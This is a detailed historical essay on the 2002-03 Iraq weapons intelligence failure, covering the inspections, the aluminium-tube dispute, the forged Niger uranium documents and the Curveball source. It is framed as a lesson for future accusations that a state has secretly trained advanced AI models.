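# The 2003 Iraq weapons intelligence failure and what it teaches about accusations of secret AI training

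## Iraq's weapons, the inspectors and the road to 2002

On 19 March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq. The main reason they gave was that Saddam Hussein's government held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme, in breach of terms it had accepted after the Gulf War of 1991. These three kinds of weapons are together called weapons of mass destruction, or WMD. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq four months before the invasion, had reported no proof of such weapons and had asked for more time. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year and found no stockpiles or active programmes. Iraq had got rid of nearly all its forbidden weapons in the early 1990s, many of them in secret.

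The same kind of accusation can arise wherever states agree to give up something dangerous that is easy to hide. If governments agreed to limit the training of the most capable AI models, for example, one might accuse another of secretly training such a model and claim a right to stop it by force.

### The ceasefire and its terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1 with two abstentions, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare all its chemical and biological weapons, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and material for nuclear weapons, along with the related laboratories and factories. It then had to accept the destruction or removal of everything on the list under international supervision. The ban on buying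 Iraqi goods, mainly oil, could end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had done this. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April.

A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled supervision of the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, handled the nuclear side. The resolution allowed 45 days to write a plan for the weapons and another 45 to carry it out, but the work was still unfinished more than seven years later.

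UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq admitted to having some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having any biological weapons programme. The denial was false. In June Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium towards weapons grade. In September inspectors found documents proving that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi guards would not let them leave the car park with the papers. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, the stand-off lasted a week and ended only when the Security Council issued an ultimatum.

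### What US intelligence had missed

The size of that nuclear programme shocked officials in Washington. In November 1990 the US agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq did have such a programme, that it was pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once, and that Iraq had been far closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. The IAEA had missed the programme too. Before the war it had affirmed that Iraq was not diverting its declared nuclear material, and many people took that to mean Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme.

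A presidential commission later investigated the intelligence failure of 2002. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study* (2005), traces part of that failure to this earlier one. Analysts who had once underestimated Iraq did not want to do it again. They worked from the guess that Iraq had kept some weapons and was hiding them. The commission thought the guess reasonable, given Iraq's record, but found that over the years it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to want proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some read evidence against their view as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them.

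### Weapons destroyed without proof

Iraq gave plenty of reason for suspicion. In 1991 it handed over part of its arsenal and kept the rest. According to UNSCOM briefing material reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles but retained 85, along with more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept some of these weapons but claimed to have secretly destroyed those the previous summer. It had little proof to offer when asked. In a November 1997 letter, it told the Security Council that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it.

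Inspectors dug up fragments in the desert and compared Iraq's account with old aerial photographs. The evidence sometimes supported the account and sometimes contradicted it. Iraq produced a document to show that it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but photographs from that day showed no warheads and no activity there. In another case, Iraq coached its witnesses for six years to support a false date for the destruction of some missile launchers.

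In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq responded by releasing a large cache of hidden documents. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) concedes that Iraq had substantially misled the commission for its first four years, and that the commission had to withdraw favourable findings because it had taken Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on the commission wanted physical or documentary evidence for everything, but no such evidence existed for much of what Iraq had blown up, buried or melted down.

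Inspectors call such items unaccounted for, meaning that they know a weapon once existed but cannot confirm its destruction, not that it still exists. UNSCOM could not account for about 500 bombs because too little of them was left to count, or for 550 artillery shells full of mustard agent that Iraq said it had lost. The shells were more worrying because a dozen similar ones turned up in 1997 and 1998 with their contents still in excellent condition.

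Estimates of Iraq's hidden Scud missiles show how widely guesses can vary when records are missing. The U.S. Department of Defense has collected several. In 1992 the Director of Central Intelligence estimated "perhaps hundreds", his successor estimated 100 to 200, and in 1996 an Iraqi defector said about 40. In a joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, US agencies inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounts that it still had up to a few dozen. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any after 1991.

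### Four years without inspectors

For all the obstruction, the inspections worked better than most people realised at the time. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) credits UNSCOM with overseeing the destruction of thousands of chemical weapons and hundreds of tons of chemical agent, and with a monitoring system that kept Iraq from reviving its programmes while inspectors were present. (UNMOVIC was UNSCOM's successor, so this is not a disinterested verdict, but the findings after the invasion bear it out.)

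The inspectors could not certify that nothing remained. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq was keeping forbidden items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that the ceasefire required disclosure from Iraq and that only Iraq had the information. That reasoning is hard to fault. But by then Iraq's basic claim, that it no longer had the weapons, was close to the truth, and Iraq had lied so often that no outsider could tell.

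Meanwhile the Security Council was becoming divided. Russia and France wanted inspections to end so that sanctions could end, and allegations that UNSCOM had served as cover for espionage damaged its standing. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998 because Iraq would not cooperate, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq over the next few days. A year later the Council created UNMOVIC, but Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. Iraq worked on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away. Foreign governments had lost their best source of information about other suspected weapons work when they had most reason to distrust Iraq.

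### After 11 September 2001

By 2001 Saddam was winning his fight against sanctions, as illicit trade grew and international support for the embargo faded. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the opening chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's key findings, describes ending sanctions as his first aim throughout the period, ahead of any weapons programme. Charles Duelfer, who led the later phase of the weapons search, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that things would have gone very differently for the regime without the attacks of 11 September 2001 (*The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005).

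The September 11 attacks changed how much risk the US government would accept, though they revealed nothing new about Iraq's arsenal. Before the attacks, a small chance that Iraq had hidden weapons and would give some to terrorists had seemed tolerable and containable. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in a morning, the same chance looked intolerable because the possible harm seemed much larger and more real. On 7 October 2002 President George W. Bush warned that Iraq could "on any given day" hand a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists. Two years later, when the weapons had still not been found, he defended the invasion in the same way, saying that the country had awakened after the attacks to "an even greater danger", in a speech quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004).

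His own agencies were much less sure of the link. In their October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq appeared to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being. They had only low confidence in their view on whether a desperate Saddam might share weapons with al-Qaeda.

The institutions that argued over Iraq in the following months had different jobs. The US agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the intelligence offices of the Defense and State Departments, jointly produced the estimate and recorded their disagreements in it. Britain, Washington's closest ally, was led by Prime Minister Tony Blair and had its own Joint Intelligence Committee. UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, and the IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, inspected sites in Iraq and reported to the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members, and any of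 its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution.

### The estimate and the findings

The Iraq Survey Group had some 1,750 staff and had visited about 1,200 suspect sites by October 2004. Its results, set beside the estimate, look like this:

| | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | In most agencies' view, Iraq is rebuilding its programme and will probably have a weapon within the decade | Saddam ended the programme in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it |
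| Chemical | Iraq is making mustard and nerve agents again and probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production; a few old, abandoned munitions |
| Biological | Every part of an offensive programme is active, and mobile plants can make agent | Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it abandoned the programme in the mid-1990s; no evidence of stockpiles or mobile plants |
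| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the 150-kilometre limit, and a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scuds | Iraq did exceed the limit; no evidence of hidden Scuds |

The commission's *Case Study* says the missile ranges were almost the only thing the agencies got right. It says they were wrong to judge that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft, probably to spread biological agents.

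Iraq still broke the missile limits, ran undeclared laboratories in its intelligence service and lied to inspectors to the end. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that Iraq could probably have produced mustard agent in quantity within three to six months. Duelfer could not rule out that some material had left the country before the war, although he judged that no hidden stocks remained. But the public case for war was that Iraq already had the weapons.

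### Fabricated, inflated or honestly mistaken

A claim of emergency can be false in different ways. It is fabricated if somebody made up the evidence. It is inflated if people present the evidence as stronger, or the danger as nearer, than those familiar with the evidence can justify. It is honestly mistaken if its proponents believe it and describe the evidence fairly as they understand it, but are wrong.

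A case, or even a single claim, can involve fabrication, mistaken belief and exaggeration. For example, an informant might invent a story, an analyst might believe it, and a minister might repeat it with more certainty than the analyst had. The person who fabricates the evidence may have no connection with the government that acts on it.

The Iraq case includes examples of fabrication, honest error and exaggeration. An informant code-named Curveball invented the reports behind most of the claims about mobile biological plants, and somebody forged the letters that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger. The analysts' starting assumption that Iraq had kept some weapons looks like an honest mistake. An example of exaggeration is Vice President Dick Cheney's statement in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had WMD. In the October estimate, the intelligence agencies acknowledged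 that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the agencies' assessments, but that finding does not cover how politicians used them.

### September 2002 to March 2003

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, has gathered many of the records behind these dates.

- 12 September 2002: The US government publishes its charges against Iraq in *A Decade of Deception and Defiance*.
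- 24 September: Britain publishes a dossier on Iraq's weapons, with a foreword by Blair.
- October: The US agencies issue their estimate.
- 8 November: The Security Council adopts resolution 1441, which demands tougher inspections and threatens "serious consequences".
- 27 November: Inspections resume after almost four years.
- 7 December: Iraq submits a declaration of some 12,000 pages and says that it has no WMD programmes.
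- 28 January 2003: Bush tells Congress, citing British intelligence, that Iraq has sought uranium in Africa.
- 5 February: Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the American case to the Security Council.
- Early March: Iraq begins to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles on UN orders.
- 7 March: ElBaradei reports no evidence that Iraq has revived its nuclear weapons programme.
- 17 March: The United States and Britain give up seeking a second resolution to authorise force.
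- 19 March: The invasion begins.

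## The nuclear claim: aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

At the end of 2000, US intelligence agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. Less than two years later, most of them had decided that it was rebuilding, mainly because Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes. The agencies also had reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. Most analysts gave those reports little weight, but they became better known than the tubes because President Bush used the uranium claim in his 2003 State of the Union address and the documents behind it turned out to be forgeries.

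### An order for 60,000 tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the specifications. Each tube was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. The buyers wanted the metal anodised, which gives it a protective coating, and the tubes wrapped in wax paper and packed separately. In June 2001 authorities abroad seized a shipment of about 2,000 tubes, and American analysts obtained samples.

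UN rules barred Iraq from importing tubes of this alloy wider than 75 mm for any purpose, so it was breaking sanctions. The dispute was over whether it was also building a bomb.

The rules exist because such tubes can be used in gas centrifuges. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, and a bomb needs a high concentration of the rarer, slightly lighter uranium-235. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium extremely fast in a thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link thousands of them in a cascade, each passing its enriched gas to the next.

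A rotor as wide as the Iraqi tubes would have to turn about 90,000 times a minute, so its wall would move at roughly 380 metres a second, faster than sound. The stress in a thin spinning tube is about the metal's density multiplied by the square of the wall's speed, or nearly 400 megapascals here. Many ordinary aluminium alloys would fail under that stress, but 7075-T6 can withstand it with a small margin. Because the alloy is also light and easy to manufacture, at least a dozen countries use it to make small rockets.

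### The CIA's case

In its first assessment, published on 10 April 2001 and based largely on the work of one centrifuge analyst, the CIA told senior officials that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. By October 2002 it had assembled a longer argument. It said that the alloy, the dimensions and above all the tight tolerances went far beyond what a conventional rocket needed, and that the tubes resembled a centrifuge rotor that the engineer Gernot Zippe had described in an unclassified report decades earlier. It also said that Iraq was willing to pay up to $17.50 a tube and was routing the purchases through other countries to hide the buyer, and it cited a foreign intelligence service's report that Saddam was following the matter personally.

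The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional ground weapons, also supported the CIA. The center's analysts thought the tubes' walls were too thick and their tolerances too fine for rocket bodies. This greatly strengthened the CIA's case, because ruling out rockets seemed to leave centrifuges as the only explanation.

One weakness in the CIA's case was that few people could test it. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the agency produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, but most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not read them. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the senators that he had not known of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

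### The Energy Department's answer

The Energy Department, whose laboratories held most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed within a day. Its analysts noted that the tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had successfully tested in 1990. They saw no sign that Iraq was seeking the other parts that thousands of centrifuges would need. The buyers were also getting quotes from several suppliers and haggling over the price, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret weapons project. At that stage, the analysts admitted that they knew of no Iraqi rocket that matched the tubes exactly.

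On 9 May 2001, seventeen months before the October 2002 estimate, the Energy Department reported another possible use for the aluminium tubes Iraq had ordered. In 1996 IAEA inspectors had found more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions at the Nasser metalworks in Baghdad. Iraq had declared that those tubes were for 81-mm rockets, copied from an Italian air-launched rocket called the Medusa.

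The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the rocket tubes with the centrifuge designs that the CIA had in mind:

| | Tubes Iraq sought, 2001–02 | Rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Iraq's early centrifuge | Beams centrifuge | Closest Zippe centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 651 mm | about 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 84 mm | 69.85 mm | 74.2 mm |
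| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 96 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 6 mm | 3.175 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | another aluminium alloy | another aluminium alloy | another aluminium alloy |

The Beams design dates from the American bomb project of the Second World War, and nobody has enriched uranium with a cascade of such machines. Iraq tried a version in the late 1980s and gave it up because of vibration and leaking seals. German engineers then helped Iraq build a better machine with a carbon-fibre rotor. The Energy Department expected Iraq to go back to that machine if it restarted its centrifuge work, since Iraq had the drawings and had seen one run.

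CIA analysts used a different version of this chart. They left out the 1996 rocket tubes and gave the Zippe rotor a wall of up to 2.8 mm, which made the rotor look much more like the Iraqi tubes. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, and he told them the walls of his rotors were never thicker than 1 mm.

Thick walls matter because they make the rotor heavier and harder to keep steady. Iraq could have machined the tubes down, but the Energy Department thought that would take extensive new research and still produce a poor centrifuge. It estimated that Iraq would have needed 12,000 to 16,000 of these centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Only Russia and the European consortium Urenco were known to have run more than 10,000 centrifuges of any kind.

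In reply to some of this, CIA analysts said they thought Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and the old aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without extensive foreign help. That is a fair point, and the presidential commission's *Case Study* treated the tubes' fitness for centrifuges as a closer question than their fitness for rockets. Still, when Energy Department analysts asked which design Iraq was supposedly following, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

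### Tolerances, prices and spin tests

A tolerance is the amount by which a finished part may differ from its stated size. The CIA thought the tolerances Iraq specified for the tubes were far tighter than a cheap battlefield rocket needed, but the Energy Department thought they were two to five times too loose for a centrifuge rotor. Machining the walls down to make a rotor would also have undone much of the precision Iraq had asked for.

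Rocket engineers at the Defense Department told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tubes were more precise than they needed to be but "perfectly usable" for rockets. They explained that inexperienced engineers copying someone else's design tend to ask for more precision than they need, to be safe. The Army analysts who had called the tolerances excessive did not know the tolerances of Iraq's own rocket or of the Medusa. They also did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which the Energy Department had published.

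The other arguments for a nuclear purpose were no stronger. The price of $17.50 was not high, since an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube without any special tolerances. Iraq hid its purchases of many goods, including some it could have bought legally. The report of Saddam's personal interest came from a single conversation, and two CIA officers who were present remembered it differently. Iraq also had a reason to anodise the tubes, because it had stored its earlier ones outdoors without a coating and thousands had corroded.

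In the estimate, the CIA also cited a test in which a tube had spun at 60,000 revolutions a minute, two-thirds of the working speed. Its contractors later ran 31 tests. One sample reached 90,000 revolutions a minute and held for 65 minutes without visible damage, while three others went somewhat faster and deformed. The Energy Department objected that a rotor has to run at full speed for years, so it must survive speeds about 20 per cent higher. When asked why the CIA had not involved the Energy Department in the tests, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

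### How "could be used" became evidence of use

Everybody agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge. The CIA told policymakers this and also warned them that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' likely purpose. The October 2002 estimate similarly stated that all agencies believed about 25,000 centrifuges based on such tubes could produce enough uranium for two bombs a year. This was true, but it had little bearing on what Iraq was doing.

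Judging what an object is for requires comparing explanations. If Iraq wanted rockets, one would expect it to order exactly these tubes, because it had used them before. Tubes for centrifuges would be expected to have a different diameter, thinner walls and a better material, and to be ordered along with bearings and end caps. The tubes could have worked in centrifuges, so the second explanation was possible, but the first fit the order better. The *Case Study* commission concluded that analysts who focused on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges had in effect set aside the evidence that they were better suited to rockets.

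Iraq said all along that the tubes were for rockets. The Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the disagreement in Washington. Some suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had hidden an entire nuclear programme before 1991. But Iraq had declared the matching tubes in 1996, five years before the disputed order, so it was unlikely to have invented the rocket explanation to cover for that order.

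The CIA could have checked Iraq's explanation for the tubes against the Medusa rocket. One of its officers proposed getting the rocket's exact specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused on the ground that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts who reason this way count Iraq's explanation as evidence against Iraq and see no reason to collect evidence that might support the explanation. The commission described the result as a hypothesis that "literally could not be disproved".

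### Three positions in one estimate

The agencies met on 25 September 2002 to agree the text and ended up with three positions. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two other agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges and gave "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for something else but that Iraq was reviving its programme anyway. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the centrifuge claim and the claim that Iraq was reviving its programme.

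The State Department's dissent has held up well. Its analysts accepted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep the means to build them. But they wrote that the activities they saw did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full programme. They accepted the Energy Department's judgement on the centrifuge question and added some reasons of their own, including the huge quantity of tubes and Iraq's unusual carelessness about secrecy. They also refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, because they saw no programme on which to base a date, though they did not claim to know that none existed.

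The Energy Department's position was odder, because it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme without counting the tubes as evidence. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, the reassignment of some scientists, activity at suspect sites and the reports of uranium from Africa. The magnets and tools were dual-use items, and no report tied them to a nuclear customer. The estimate also wrongly described the staff of a planned magnet plant as veterans of Iraq's centrifuge programme, when they had worked on a different enrichment method that used magnets. An Energy Department analyst later told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. He also said that nobody had pressed the department to agree. Both statements may be true, because officials can tell which answer will be unwelcome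 without being pressed.

The majority therefore looked more solid than it was. Every agency but one endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the best-informed of them had rejected the main evidence for it, and the others had been unimpressed by the evidence that agency preferred. The public version of the estimate showed much less of this disagreement.

### The Niger reports and the checks of 2002

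Between October 2001 and March 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of a uranium deal between Niger and Iraq. The first mentioned several tons. According to the second, Niger had agreed in July 2000 to sell Iraq 500 tons a year, and the service supplied what it called the verbatim text of the agreement. The material was yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate that needs a lot of processing before it can be enriched.

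CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts found the detail impressive, but the State Department's analysts did not believe it. They reasoned that a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium from the mine to the port, that a shipment that large would be hard to hide, and that Iraq would be taking an enormous risk for something it already had. About 550 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium were stored at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the IAEA inspected them once a year.

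In February 2002, Vice President Cheney asked for the CIA's view after reading about the deal. That month, the US ambassador to Niger, Barbro Owens-Kirkpatrick, pressed the foreign minister for assurances. She and a visiting US general, Carlton Fulford, also met Niger's president, who promised to keep the uranium "in safe hands". The same month, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who knew the country, to talk to former officials. Wilson and Owens-Kirkpatrick both thought a sale was very unlikely.

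Wilson did report one detail that suggested Iraq might have wanted uranium. A former prime minister, Ibrahim Mayaki, told him that in June 1999 a businessman had asked him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations". Mayaki took this to mean uranium, and he steered the conversation away from trade because Iraq was under sanctions. By Wilson's later account, nobody at the meeting said what the phrase meant.

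The State Department's analysts thought Wilson's trip supported their doubts. Most other analysts thought it made the original reports slightly more believable, because of the 1999 meeting. They gave little weight to Niger's denials, since they expected Niger to deny a secret deal whether or not there was one. The CIA did not tell Cheney what Wilson had found.

In November 2002 the US Navy reported that uranium from Niger was in a warehouse in Benin, bound for Iraq. An American officer visited the warehouse on 17 December and saw bales of cotton. He had no radiation detector, so he could not rule out uranium underneath, and his findings did not circulate until February 2003. Nobody contacted the businessman whose phone number was in the Navy's report.

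In the October estimate, the agencies stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later judged this an overstatement. The passage stayed out of the key judgments because hardly anyone thought it important to the nuclear case. The State Department called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", but a hurried reformatting put its comment in an annex about the tubes, some 60 pages from the claim it disputed, and the department's own analysts did not notice.

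### Out of one speech and into another

Bush's staff wrote in a draft of his speech on Iraq, due to be given in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, that the country had been "caught" trying to buy up to 500 tons of uranium oxide from Africa. On 5 October the CIA asked them to remove the sentence, but they only softened it. Tenet then telephoned the deputy national security adviser to say that the president should not be "a fact witness" on the subject. The CIA followed up with a fax explaining that the evidence was weak, that one of the two mines in question had flooded and the French controlled the other, and that Iraq already had plenty of uranium oxide. Bush gave the speech without the claim.

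That should have settled the matter, but on the day of the speech the CIA suggested that another White House paper include the words "sought uranium from Africa". It suggested the same wording again in January. Different parts of the agency were giving the White House conflicting advice, and the agency's leaders had no system for noticing the conflict.

The claim returned in Bush's State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, when he told Congress that "the British government has learned" of a recent attempt by Saddam to obtain significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Britain had made the claim in its September dossier. Before the speech, a CIA official and a member of the National Security Council staff had discussed the sentence by telephone and agreed to cite the British, whose document was already public. Both later said they had talked about protecting secret sources and had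 never discussed whether the claim was true. Tenet received a draft the day before the speech but did not read it.

Attributing the claim to Britain made the sentence publishable, but it did not inform Congress that the CIA had told senators in October that the British had stretched the evidence. Nobody at the CIA asked the White House to remove the claim this time. The agency's nuclear analysts still thought Iraq was probably looking for uranium in Africa.

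### How the forgery came out

By then the US government had had copies of the documents themselves for more than three months. An Italian journalist had taken them to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002 and asked for help authenticating them. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for the documents. The State Department's Iraq nuclear analyst was immediately suspicious. A companion document with the same embassy stamp described a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the world's major powers, which he found "completely implausible".

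He offered copies to the other agencies. Someone from the CIA apparently took a set back to the office and filed it in a vault. On 13 January the State Department analyst wrote to colleagues that the uranium agreement was probably a hoax, and the CIA's analysts asked for copies. They received the papers on 16 January, twelve days before the address. They noticed some inconsistencies and sent the papers for translation.

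The IAEA had asked for information on 6 January, after the State Department mentioned Niger in a public fact sheet. The US government handed over the documents on 4 February and admitted in an accompanying note that it could not confirm the reports. The inspectors compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, interviewed Iraqi officials, and on 3 March told the US mission in Vienna that the documents were fakes.

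*Case Study* lists the faults in the Niger documents, including bad letterheads, forged signatures, misspellings and wrong titles for officials and institutions. The supposed agreement cited an out-of-date law and referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The same mistake had appeared in one of the three intelligence reports the CIA received before April 2002, so an analyst could have caught it a year earlier by checking a calendar. The wrong weekday alone would have proved little, but it would have been a good reason to investigate further.

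In April the CIA recalled its three reports after concluding that they had been based on the forged papers. In June it told Tenet in an internal memorandum that it no longer had enough other evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The Senate committee left it to the FBI to determine who had forged the papers and why.

### Did Britain have separate evidence?

A British review chaired by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, concluded in July 2004 that both the British claim and Bush's sentence were well founded. Butler argued that Iraqi officials were known to have visited Niger in 1999, that Britain had intelligence from several sources that they went there for uranium, and that this was credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, so their exposure did not refute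 it. The review added that the evidence did not show that Iraq had bought any uranium, and Britain had never claimed that it had.

The logic is sound, because a forged contract does not prove that Iraq never tried to buy uranium. But the British reports remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the several sources were independent of each other or of the forger. The French case shows why independence matters. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which seemed to confirm the claim. The following March, the Americans learned that the French had relied on the same forged documents.

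The evidence from Iraq also points against an attempt to buy uranium. The Iraq Survey Group questioned Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991. He said that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had visited Niger in 1999 to invite its president to Baghdad, and the ambassador gave the same account in public. Both men had an interest in denying an attempt. But the investigators also found a May 2001 report from an Iraqi embassy that had turned away a Ugandan businessman offering to sell uranium because of sanctions. Butler may have been right that the British assessment was reasonable at the time, but it was probably wrong.

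### The verdicts

ElBaradei reported the IAEA's findings on both matters to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003, twelve days before the invasion. According to the verbatim record of the Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), he said the Niger documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them were unfounded. He was a little more cautious about the tubes, saying that they were "not likely" to have been meant for centrifuges, that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the necessary redesign, and that the agency would keep investigating.

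The inspectors had much more evidence than Iraq's word. They found the Nasser plant making rockets, with 13,000 finished and in stock, and its managers expected to run out of usable tubes within 12 to 18 months. They also used committee minutes and purchase records to trace the origin of the puzzling tolerances. Iraqi engineers had set the original figures before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and a series of committees each changed the specifications to try to fix them. The inspectors could match the ministry's internal requests for tighter tolerances to new requests to suppliers.

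Secretary of State Powell was not persuaded. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting, he reminded the Council that the IAEA had come within days of clearing Iraq in 1991, shortly before the discovery of its secret programme. He added that a European country had supplied evidence that Iraq's tolerances made no sense for unguided rockets. The first point was a reason to check the IAEA's work, but it did not identify anything wrong with the paper trail. The second relied on what a sensible engineer would order, but the inspectors had just explained why Iraq's engineers had ordered something different.

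After the war, the Iraq Survey Group agreed with the IAEA. It concluded that rockets best explained the tubes and found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium from abroad after 1991. Iraq had, however, tried to import high-precision tubes while accepting cruder domestic ones for the same rockets. The investigators attributed this inconsistency largely to fear and bad management. The minister in charge demanded quick results, and engineers tightened the specifications partly to look as though they were solving the problem. Iraq also owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 mm in diameter, bought before 1990. These were wider than the tubes and would have suited a centrifuge better, but Iraq was using them to make rockets.

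### A real object and a false document

The tubes were real, and nobody disputed their measurements. The mistake was about their purpose, and the remedy was to compare them honestly with the rocket and let centrifuge experts and rocket experts see each other's evidence. The Niger documents first had to be checked for authenticity, which the IAEA did within a month of receiving them by examining the letterheads and signatures and comparing the documents with a sample of real correspondence.

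The mistake about the Niger documents was easier to correct than the one about the aluminium tubes. The CIA accepted within days the inspectors' finding that the documents were forged. No inspection could clear the tubes as completely, because with enough work they could have been used in a centrifuge. The suspicion could therefore persist without anyone lying. As late as March 2005, the CIA had still not published a correction, although its analysts had come to agree that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

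## The biological and chemical claims: one false source and missing stocks

Before October 2002, the US agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the October estimate they wrote, with "high confidence", that it had them, along with mobile plants for making more. Nearly all their information about the plants came from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question until a year after the invasion. At the same time, the agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical stocks to as much as 500 metric tons of agent. Analysts based that figure mainly on gaps in Iraq's old accounts and on estimates of what Iraq could make and deliver. Their belief that Iraq had restarted production came mainly from satellite pictures of tanker trucks.

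### The engineer's story

The engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. His request led to interviews with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). Alwan told the BND that Iraq had started a secret programme in 1995 to make germ agents in vehicles, so that inspectors would not find a fixed plant. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he described seven production units at six sites, with three of the units already making agent. He said the cover story was a genuine government project for cleaning seed. He also named engineers who had worked on the units and said he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

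The story was easy to believe. When Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme in 1995, it said it had made 30,165 litres of agent before the Gulf War. US agencies had thought it might have made up to 1,000. Mobile plants would also explain why nobody had found a new factory. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the agencies judged that these plants could probably make as much agent in three to six months as Iraq had made before the Gulf War.

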